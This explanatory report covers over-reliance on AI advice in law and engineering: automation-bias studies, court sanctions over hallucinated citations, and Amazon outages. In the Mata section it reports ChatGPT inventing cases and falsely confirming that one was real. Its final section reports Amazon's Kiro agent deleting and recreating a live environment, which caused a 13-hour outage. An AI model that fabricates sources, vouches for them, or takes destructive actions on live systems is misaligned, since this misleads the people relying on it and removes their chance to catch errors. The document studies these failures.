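# Over-reliance on AI advice in expert and technical work: documented cases, their costs and how often it happens

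## What counts as relying too much on AI advice?

Over-reliance on AI means accepting wrong output from an AI system when one could have rejected or checked it. Examples include a lawyer who files a brief citing a nonexistent case and a programmer who accepts suggested code that contains a security hole. Psychologists were already studying the problem in the 1990s with simulated cockpits, and medical researchers have studied it in software that interprets heart tracings or checks prescriptions. Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot that produces text, code or images on request, has since spread the problem to almost any skilled job that involves reading and writing.

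In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish over-reliance, which is something people do, from trust, which is something they feel, because either can occur without the other. A person may doubt a tool but follow it anyway to save time, or trust it and still look up every source. They also describe over-reliance as typically unintentional.

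### Why language models produce fluent falsehoods

Most AI systems that give written advice use a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that actually follow each passage. They then train it further, partly on human ratings, to make its answers more useful. To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Many products also let the model search the web or a store of documents before it answers.

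Next-word prediction does not by itself separate true sentences from false ones that look similar. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that such a training objective captures only part of what developers want, which is a product that gives accurate information. A legal citation, for example, has a standard form, with two parties, a volume, a page and a year, and a model that has learned the form can fill it in with a case that never existed. Researchers use the term hallucination for invented output that an AI system presents as fact. Hallucinations are worded as confidently as the rest of a model's output, and according to Ibrahim and colleagues, current models cannot reliably signal when they are unsure. Models have become better at recalling facts, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that leading models still gave confident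 wrong answers at significant rates. Letting a model draw on retrieved documents reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them.

### Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka describes two kinds of error that result. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence. A doctor makes an omission error by overlooking a dangerous drug combination because the prescribing software raised no alert, and a commission error by prescribing a wrong dose that the software recommended.

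Skitka tested both with 80 students, who each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response, and for six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the instruments were always right.

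Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce. Those without it missed 0.18 of the same six, so the aid caused the lapses, not general inattention. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On average, they estimated that 82% of the aid's directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so they did not think it was infallible. These were students in a laboratory with nothing at stake, so the results are limited evidence about pilots.

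Complacency, a related term, means poor monitoring of an automated system by someone whose attention is elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias and found that people become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They treat the two as overlapping effects of how people allocate attention. Both occur in experts as well as novices, and automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That is probably too strong, because the evidence on training is mixed. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, cites one experiment in which training seemed to help, mainly against commission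 errors, and another that found no effect.

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed this research in medicine, and Goddard's doctoral thesis contains a longer version of the review. Goddard screened 13,821 papers and kept 74. Most of the studies found that people performed better overall with decision software than without it. To isolate the effect of bad advice, Goddard pooled four healthcare experiments, three on reading electrocardiograms (heart tracings) and one on spotting errors in medication orders. Participants shown wrong computer output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) in control groups without it. The pooled relative risk was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

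That result is often repeated as "a 26% higher risk of error", which is easy to misread because the increase is relative. In absolute terms, the wrong output added about 12 errors per 100 decisions, on cases hard enough that people without it already got four in ten wrong.

### What changes when the adviser writes prose

A cockpit aid covers a handful of events, and its operators can learn roughly how often it fails at each. Advice from an LLM differs in two ways, according to Okumura (2026) in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*. It comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it more credible, and it has the same voice in every field, so users who have no procedure for checking advice in a particular field have little to judge it by. A chatbot will discuss the load on a beam and the tax on an inheritance with equal assurance, but good answers about one are weak evidence that it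 will be right about the other. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an "illusion of universal competence". They add that an LLM's output can be partly correct, which makes it harder to decide whether to accept or reject it. If a memo has nine sound references and one invented one, for example, the sound references make the invented one more believable.

AI advice can also leave out warnings just when someone is about to act on it. Okumura gave four models from 2026 a set of business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data could not show that one caused the other. When the prompt framed the question as academic scrutiny, the models declined to draw a causal conclusion in 92% to 100% of trials, depending on the model. When it asked for practical recommendations on the same data, they declined in only 7% to 18%. A single follow-up request to reconsider the causal relationship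 brought the caution back in at least 71% of cases, so the models were evidently able to give the warning they had left out. All six scenarios concerned companies adopting generative AI, so the size of the drop may differ in medicine or engineering.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent prose makes people over-rely on AI more than they did on older aids, but found no study that had tested this directly.

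There is better evidence that automation bias carries over to AI. Bengio and colleagues, whose report draws on more than 100 experts, conclude that the bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. They also report that evidence from tasks done with generative AI accumulated during 2025. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they held a favourable view of AI. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Outside researchers have little access to records of how people use chatbots, and few studies follow users over time.

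### A hundred decisions

Rejecting correct AI advice also does harm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, calls this under-reliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses an accurate AI-generated diagnosis. Such a doctor may lose a patient as a result. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which requires being able to tell the difference.

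In an invented example, a professional makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with AI advice, and the advice is right 80 times. Working alone, the same professional would be right 70 times.

| | User followed the advice | User rejected the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | 75 (correct decision) | 5 (error: under-reliance) | 80 |
| **Advice wrong** | 12 (error: over-reliance) | 8 (correct decision) | 20 |
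| **Total** | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the user adopts, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Overall accuracy is 83%, because the user makes 75 plus 8 correct decisions out of 100. This user adopts most of the wrong advice but still gets 13 more decisions right than without any advice. A user who followed every piece of advice, with an acceptance rate of 100%, would still get 80 right.

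However, the acceptance rate overstates the influence of the advice, because some of those 12 errors would have happened anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) addresses this by recording the user's first answer, then the advice, then the final answer. Where the first answer already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the user relied on it. If the professional's unaided accuracy of 70% holds for both rows of the table, 14 of the 20 decisions with wrong advice started out correct. The user abandoned the correct answer in 6 of those 14, or 43% by this stricter count, and kept it in 8. The user had already made the other 6 accepted errors before seeing the advice. In the top row, the user corrected 19 of 24 initial mistakes after seeing the advice. Subtracting the 6 new errors leaves the net gain of 13.

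In real studies too, advice can improve overall performance while leading people into some errors. In Skitka's simulator, aided students responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for unaided students, despite the wrong directives they followed. Goddard found four medical studies that recorded answers before and after computer advice, in which clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. One of the four also counted switches from wrong to right, which occurred in 12% of cases, compared with 6% for the reverse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer AI system with 28 pathology experts and found a right-to-wrong switch rate of about 7%, although their overall performance improved.

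Accuracy gives every error equal weight, but errors in expert work are seldom equally serious. In the example, the advice does net harm if a new error is, on average, more than 19/6 (about 3.2) times as harmful as a repaired one would have been. A user who sees mostly repairs may not notice the net harm.

The definitions also differ on whether to judge reliance by its result. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, however sensible it looked beforehand. Ibrahim and colleagues write of relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, which depends on what the user could reasonably expect of it. On this second view, the cost of checking matters. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, an undetected error costs *L*, and a check that reliably finds errors costs *c*, then checking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If one output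 in a hundred is wrong and an undetected error costs $20,000, any check under $200 is worth making. Hardly any check is worth making on the wording of a routine email, because an error there costs so little.

### Four conditions for a case

Outside the laboratory nobody records the user's first answer, and often all that survives is a court ruling, an official inquiry or a news story. An incident from working life counts as a case of costly over-reliance if it meets four conditions:

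1. The AI output was wrong.
2. A person acted on it.
3. A cost followed.
4. Checking would probably have prevented the cost.

The first condition requires evidence about the output, such as a saved conversation, an admission or a citation to a source that can't be found. Correct output that someone misread does not qualify. The second requires that the person filed, built, prescribed or paid something because of the output, so an error that a colleague catches in draft is a near miss. Whether the output prompted the action is often disputed, since people in trouble have a motive to blame the software for their own mistakes. The cost may be money, injury or lost time, and it may fall on someone who never used the AI, such as a client or a patient.

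The fourth condition depends on what checks were available. Verification means comparing an output with something independent of the AI, such as the cited source, a test or a physical inspection. Asking the same chatbot whether its answer is correct does not count. A search in a legal database can expose an invented case in minutes, whereas a wrong forecast may have been impossible to detect at the time. The condition includes the word "probably" because nobody can rerun the event with the check added.

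Harm done by an AI agent acting on its own does not meet the test. An agent is an AI system that carries out actions itself, such as changing files or running commands, and Bengio and colleagues note that its failures can do damage before a human can step in. If an agent deletes a database on its own, no one has accepted wrong advice. The incident would qualify if an engineer had read the proposed command and approved it. Ibrahim and colleagues use a broader definition that includes the inappropriate delegation of decisions, so counts based on it will be higher.

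Deliberate deception does not count as over-reliance either. If a lawyer files a citation knowing that it is invented, the software has not misled them. A lawyer who only suspects that the citation is wrong, but files it without checking, has over-relied.

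## What happened when lawyers and judges used invented case law?

Law has the fullest public record of over-reliance on AI of any profession, mainly because of how courts work. Each side's lawyers check the other side's filings for weaknesses, and a citation gives them an exact volume and page to look up. Judges who find that a case does not exist usually say so in a public decision. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a brief in a US federal court certifies that its arguments rest on existing law or a reasonable case for changing it. The judge can impose penalties, known as sanctions, if the lawyer made no reasonable inquiry. A sanctions order over an invented citation therefore tends to document all four conditions for a case of costly over-reliance: the wrong output, the filing, the cost and the check that the lawyer skipped.

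Invented cases are harder to catch when the opponent cannot check citations. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, includes the Connecticut decision *Cojom v. Roblen*, in which a lawyer cited three invented cases against someone who had no lawyer. The judge had to find them without help from the other side, and fined the lawyer $500.

False quotations from real cases are harder to spot than invented cases, because a search for the case name finds a genuine decision. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a government lawyer named Renfer cited a page of a real ruling for a statement that extra documents "may exist". The court found neither those words nor the principle in that ruling. Renfer, a federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience, announced his resignation at a hearing on March 10, 2026, according to National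 Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours*.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had missed the two-year deadline for such claims under the Montreal Convention, a treaty. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer with about 30 years in litigation, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had suspended the deadline. Judge P. Kevin Castel described what Schwartz did next in *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023. Schwartz also described it in a sworn declaration, which The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, reprinted in *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*.

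Schwartz worked mostly in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used for work and thought was a kind of search engine. He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and it gave a general answer that agreed with him but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. In the research prompts that Castel quoted, Schwartz never asked whether the law might favour Avianca.

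Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the brief.

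On April 11 and 12, Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine of the decisions. Schwartz found two in his firm's research service and could not find a third. He went back to ChatGPT for copies of the other six. It generated what looked like excerpts from court opinions, and Schwartz attached them to an affidavit that LoDuca signed on April 25.

The excerpts named real judges but had flaws that a reader could notice. The *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* excerpt starts as a claim over a man's death, turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight from Bangkok, and breaks off without a conclusion. Its docket number belongs to a different case. Another excerpt cites itself as precedent. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish" and said LoDuca would have seen the problem had he read just the opening passages.

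Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it. He testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was drawing on something unpublished or hard to access. In May, after Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. Schwartz first told the court that this exchange showed ChatGPT had misled him, then said it had confirmed suspicions he already had, and Castel counted the change in his account against him.

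Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them send letters to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Avianca did not ask for its legal fees. Because Castel had raised sanctions himself, the law required him to find bad faith, and he wrote that poor and sloppy research would not have been enough. He found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing papers without any inquiry and by falsely claiming to be on vacation, which won extra time. He based his finding against Schwartz largely on "conscious avoidance", meaning that Schwartz knew the cases were probably not real and avoided finding out.

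The March brief is a clear case of over-reliance. By the April affidavit, Schwartz had good reason to doubt the cases, and his silence about the failed search was also concealment. The fake cases were also easy to repeat by accident. The lawyers who defended the firm in the sanctions proceedings listed three of them in the first version of their own brief, then caught the mistake.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

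In February 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla, of the same federal court, ended a client's case because of its lawyer's citations. The toy company Flycatcher had sued a group of sellers for trademark infringement, and Steven Feldman represented one of them, Affable Avenue. Failla wrote in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that Feldman filed a motion to dismiss on June 20, 2025, and that two days later Joel MacMull, another defendant's lawyer, emailed him a list of errors. At least 13 of the cited cases did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman had quoted.

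MacMull gave Feldman a day to withdraw the brief. Feldman instead asked MacMull to check a new draft, and then falsely claimed that he had already notified the court. MacMull reported the citations to Failla on June 26. Feldman's written explanation to her included a quotation attributed to *Mata v. Avianca* that does not appear in the decision and came from a law firm's article about the case. In August he filed a further brief citing another nonexistent case, in place of a real one he had cited correctly earlier in the same lawsuit.

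At a hearing that month, Feldman described under oath how he had prepared the first brief. He had given up a legal research subscription because of the cost and found cases through Google and vLex, a research service with AI features. He then had AI review the brief three times, using vLex, a citation checker called Paxton AI and then an AI program again. He never checked the citations himself, and said he had not had time to visit a law library with free access to Westlaw or Lexis. When Failla said a quarter of his cases were hallucinations, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

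Feldman suggested that the automated checks had introduced the errors. Failla found this explanation incoherent and concluded that AI had generated the false citations while Feldman was preparing the brief. Either way, the three checks were no substitute for verification, because they missed 14 invented cases or added them.

Judge Failla struck Affable's filings and entered default judgment, so Affable lost without a decision on its defence. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) identifies the continued use of invented case law despite repeated warnings as the deciding factor. Affable's remaining remedy is presumably a malpractice suit against its lawyer, Feldman, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026).

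In October 2026 Failla also ordered Feldman to pay the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations $38,877.59 of the $43,086.59 they had asked for. National Law Review attributes most of the reduction to Feldman's limited means as a solo practitioner. Eslinger (2026) reported in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* that he had given the lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly. Feldman argued that their work had been unnecessary, but Failla disagreed because courts depend on lawyers to point out an opponent's faulty citations.

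### Second signatures and specialist tools

The largest monetary penalty among the US cases in Charlotin's database is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Joanne Couvrette had sued two of her brothers in Oregon over a family winery. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), an account by a company that sells legal data, reports that three briefs filed for her in early 2025 contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight false quotations. The brothers' lawyers identified two of the fake cases in April, but the next brief contained six more. Couvrette's lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, then filed amended versions that removed the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted cover-up and dismissed her claims permanently. She had been seeking $12 million, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against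 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

A lawyer in that case filed the material without checking it, but it is less clear who relied on the AI. Clarke cited unrebutted evidence that Couvrette herself had probably used it to draft the briefs. Brigandi told the court in July 2026 that he had never used AI, and the plaintiffs have appealed against later rulings in the case.

The local lawyer in *Couvrette*, Timothy Murphy, had to pay $14,205.66 of the total. He had put his name on the case so that Brigandi, a California lawyer, could appear in Oregon, and had left the briefs to Brigandi. LoDuca had a similar role in *Mata*. In *Withers v. Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case in which lawyers on both sides filed invented cases, two local lawyers had signed filings without reviewing them. According to the legal writer David Lat, the judge disqualified them and fined them $1,000 each. A second signature is supposed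 to add a check, but in all three cases the second lawyer relied on the first, who had not verified the citations.

Specialist legal software has not prevented the problem. In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed defense lawyer drafted appeal briefs with CoCounsel, an AI tool sold by the publisher of Westlaw. The briefs contained false quotations and misleading descriptions of earlier rulings. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the court appointed a new lawyer and restarted the briefing, and the original lawyer lost his fee.

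Some lawyers do not realise that they are using AI output. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* describes an Oregon office that had a policy against AI research. A lawyer there used AI to outline an argument, and his staff then looked for supporting cases on Westlaw and Lexis. They found few, so they tried ordinary search engines, where they came across what looked like genuine legal analysis. They copied its citations into the brief, believing they were real.

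### When the court relies on false law

Judges have also based rulings on invented cases. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, because the trial judge had relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign, which is common practice in US state courts. The wife had to appeal to get the order overturned, and the appeals court fined the lawyer $2,500.

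The following month, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained false material. The newsletter Court Watch reported that Neals acted after a lawyer in the case pointed out fake references, and that he said his ruling had been "entered in error". In October 2025 both judges told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that their staff had used AI. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Charlotin also lists a Colombian case from November 2025, in which the country's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order containing two false quotations, though the use of AI in that case is an inference.

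Judges' errors of this kind are rarer in the record than lawyers' errors, but they can do more damage because a ruling takes effect unless a party challenges it. An opponent and a judge must both miss a lawyer's false citation before it affects the outcome. Court opinions that discuss false citations can also keep them in circulation. A publisher of one Tennessee ruling added a note warning that some of the cases mentioned do not exist and removed the links to them.

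### How much of the penalty is for the error?

Courts seldom divide a sanction between the original mistake and what the lawyer did after someone noticed it, but several judges have written that candour would have reduced the penalty. Vaquill quotes two federal appeals courts on this. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said the sanction would probably have been lighter had she been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said the discipline was that severe because of their repeated lack of candour.

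Comparing cases gives a rough idea of the difference. The table draws on Castel, Failla, Vaquill and National Law Review.

| Case | False material | Lawyers' response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In re Richburg* | Cases supplied by Microsoft Copilot | Admitted the mistake and expressed remorse | Compulsory training, no fine |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* | 8 of 9 cited cases | Withdrew the motions and paid the opponent's fees | $5,000 in fines for three lawyers; one removed from the case |
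| *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission* | At least 15 citations and 9 quotations | Gave a detailed explanation and changed office procedures | $10,000 |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | 6 cases | Filed fake copies and made false statements | $5,000 |
| *In re Jackson Hospital & Clinic* | Quotations and descriptions of rulings | Filed more false citations | More than $55,000 in opponents' fees; lawyer removed from the case |
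| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | 15 cases and 8 quotations | Deleted the cases but kept the claims | $110,204.38; client's case dismissed |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* | 14 of 60 cited cases, then more | Filed more false citations | Default judgment against the client; $38,877.59 |

The lawyers who admitted their mistakes generally fared better, and only those who persisted or concealed what they had done lost their clients' cases. But the cases also differ in the number of false citations and in whether the opponent claimed fees. *Mata* fits this pattern poorly because the lawyers made false statements to the court but paid only $5,000. It was an early case, and Judge Castel considered their remorse and the publicity they had already suffered.

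*Couvrette* comes closest to putting a price on the error itself. Clarke adopted a scale from the Oregon Court of Appeals of $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each false quotation:

15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000 = $15,500

That is 14% of the total. The other $94,704.38 covers the brothers' legal fees, so it compensates them for the work that the false filings caused rather than penalizing concealment as such. The two are hard to separate, because an opponent's legal bill grows for as long as the lawyer resists. Clarke added the fees because lawyers might otherwise decide that the fixed price was worth paying for the convenience of a chatbot.

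In *Doiban*, the Oregon Court of Appeals used the same scale and arrived at a minimum of $16,500, then capped the fine at $10,000. It made the $6,500 reduction partly because of the lawyer's explanation and new procedures. The court also considered that the lawyer had responded before it published the scale, so even this case doesn't show how much candour alone reduces a fine.

In the New York case *LeTennier*, the court penalized the AI misconduct separately from other misconduct. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports a $5,000 sanction for the hallucinations and a further $2,500 each for the lawyer and the client for a frivolous appeal. Sanctions were much higher, at $47,000, in the Alabama case *Rivera v. Triad Properties*. The lawyer called his first AI error an inadvertent technical one, but Judge Anna Manasco found that it grew into repeated lying, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's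 *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026). The $47,000 therefore reflects more than reliance on a chatbot. Judging by the cases in which lawyers admitted the error, the mistake alone usually costs them between nothing and $10,000 in fines, plus any fees they have to repay.

### Charlotin's database

Charlotin includes a decision in his database if the judge discussed the use of AI more than briefly and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation or use of AI in court. The database covers people who represent themselves as well as lawyers, but The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* attributed all 129 cases then in it to lawyers.

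The number of cases has risen quickly:

| Date | Cases worldwide |
|---|---|
| Late May 2025 | 129 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |

The June figure comes from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), a short notice about the project, and the October one from Vaquill, which consulted the database on October 12. The total rose by about five cases a day both from May to June and from June to October, so the October figure fits the earlier trend. More people now use AI, opponents and judges have learned to look for its errors, and Charlotin adds older decisions as readers send them in, so the increase does not show that lawyers are becoming more careless.

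Vaquill also analysed the downloadable data for the United States, which accounts for 1,492 of the October cases. Self-represented people were responsible for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, then to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Only 158 of the 587 lawyers' cases in the database (27%) have a recorded payment above $1, and the median among those was $3,000. The database marks 116 of the 587 cases as involving professional sanctions. Many of the cases without that mark ended in a warning, or the judge disregarded the citation.

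The amounts also mix fines with legal fees. For a Colorado case, Charlotin recorded $28,000, made up of a $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs. Some entries may not involve AI. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, the judge at first did not believe the lawyers, who blamed typing errors and poor eyesight, but later accepted a technical audit that pointed to a human source. The copy of the database that records this change still includes the case. Charlotin also has a commercial interest in the subject, because he has developed a tool that checks references for hallucinations.

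The database's main limitation is that it can't give an error rate. It can show that the problem is widespread, but nobody knows how many filings contain unnoticed AI errors or how many lawyers used AI without any error.

### Which lawyers get caught

Riana Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used the database to study 114 US cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to October 2025. She read the court orders and looked up the size of each firm. Of the 129 firms and government offices, half were solo practices and 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side filed the false material in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days.

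Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT. Westlaw's AI tools came next, with six. By October 2026, Vaquill had found a named tool in 117 of the 587 cases involving lawyers, and about half of those involved ChatGPT or a related model.

Pfefferkorn points to heavy workloads and a lack of support in small practices. *Mata* and *Flycatcher* fit that explanation, since neither Schwartz nor Feldman had a subscription with full access to the cases he needed. But her figures don't show that lawyers in small firms are more likely to over-rely on AI, because small practices make up much of the US legal profession and she had no count of how many filings each kind of firm makes or how often it uses AI. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing because they have more staff to check citations. Some errors still get through, as in *Jackson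 Hospital*, where the lawyer worked for one of the largest firms in the country.

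## What happened when engineers acted on wrong AI advice?

Less is publicly known about engineers' mistakes with AI than about lawyers'. When a website fails, the company investigates in private, and outsiders learn only what it publishes or what employees share with reporters. Software failures also tend to have several causes, so even the people involved can disagree about whether an AI tool contributed. Both problems affect the most prominent case, at Amazon in March 2026.

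### Amazon's retail site

Amazon confirmed in a public statement that an engineer in its retail business had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Staff write and edit such wikis, often to record how a system works and how to change it. A page becomes outdated when someone changes the system and nobody updates the page.

An AI tool drew on an outdated wiki page and gave an engineer at Amazon a wrong recommendation. The engineer acted on it, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company considers this last failure the real cause. Amazon did not say what the page described, what the engineer changed or how many customers the incident affected.

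The tool relied on a real page that was wrong, whereas ChatGPT invented its sources in *Mata v. Avianca*. Looking up the page might therefore only have confirmed the bad advice. To catch the error, the engineer would have had to compare the advice with the live system or ask the team that ran it. An engineer working without AI might also have read the old page and made the same mistake, so it is uncertain how much the tool contributed.

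Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of its statement. The engineer made the error by following the tool's advice, so that advice was one cause, although better limits on the damage might well have kept the error small.

### Which outage was it?

Amazon's retail engineers met on March 10, 2026 to discuss a run of outages. A briefing note for the meeting, quoted in the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, described a "trend of incidents" over recent months. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the incidents' characteristics and named new uses of generative AI without established safeguards as a contributing factor. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and that the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted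 before the meeting.

Amazon replied that the meeting was a routine weekly review, that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. This reply conflicts with the note less than it seems to, because the note covered a trend going back months, whereas Amazon was describing outages from a single week. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code, if an engineer makes it by hand on an AI tool's advice. The one incident that Amazon admits involved AI tools fits both descriptions.

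Business Insider, citing internal documents, linked Amazon's AI tool Q to an incident on March 2 that caused nearly 120,000 lost orders and about 1.6 million website errors. Amazon's statement doesn't include a date for the incident involving the wiki. The March 2 incident is the most likely match, but neither Amazon, the Financial Times nor Roytburg says they are the same incident.

A much larger outage followed on March 5, when the site and app failed for nearly six hours and customers could not check out or see prices. The outage tracker Downdetector received more than 22,000 reports, according to Fortune (2026), and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". There is no good evidence that AI caused this outage, though press coverage often mentions it alongside the AI advice.

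| Incident | Reported effect | Evidence that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Retail site, March 2 | Nearly 120,000 lost orders; about 1.6 million errors | Internal documents cited by Business Insider name the tool Q |
| Retail site, March 5 | Nearly six hours; 6.3 million lost orders | None; Amazon blames a code deployment |
| Amazon's "one incident", undated | Not stated | Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate AI advice |

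Amazon admits that the advice was wrong and that the engineer acted on it, so the undated incident meets the first two conditions for a case of costly over-reliance. The outage is also a cost, though its size depends on whether the incident is linked to March 2. We don't know what the engineer could see, so it is harder to judge whether a check would have prevented the outage. Staff cuts may also have contributed. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day because of layoffs, which the company disputes.

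### "Controlled friction"

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the site. This means slowing down risky changes so that someone can notice a mistake. Roytburg takes the phrase from internal documents obtained by CNBC. Business Insider reported that the measures included review by two people.

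The Financial Times reported a more specific rule, under which junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance but introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Amazon's denial and the report of two-person review could both be accurate if the review applied to all changes, whether or not engineers used AI. A second reviewer can catch advice based on an old wiki page only if they know how the system works now, rather than relying on the same page.

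Amazon later changed its guidance to engineers on using AI. It had reportedly set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Such a target can encourage over-reliance because it rewards engineers for using AI whether or not the output is good. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company was telling employees to embrace AI but to recognise when it does not help. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the revised guidelines for software engineers put results for customers ahead of how much AI engineers use.

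### When the AI makes the change itself

An earlier disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, involved an AI agent that made changes itself rather than giving advice. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours. GeekWire reported that the service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, and that the disruption affected one region in mainland China.

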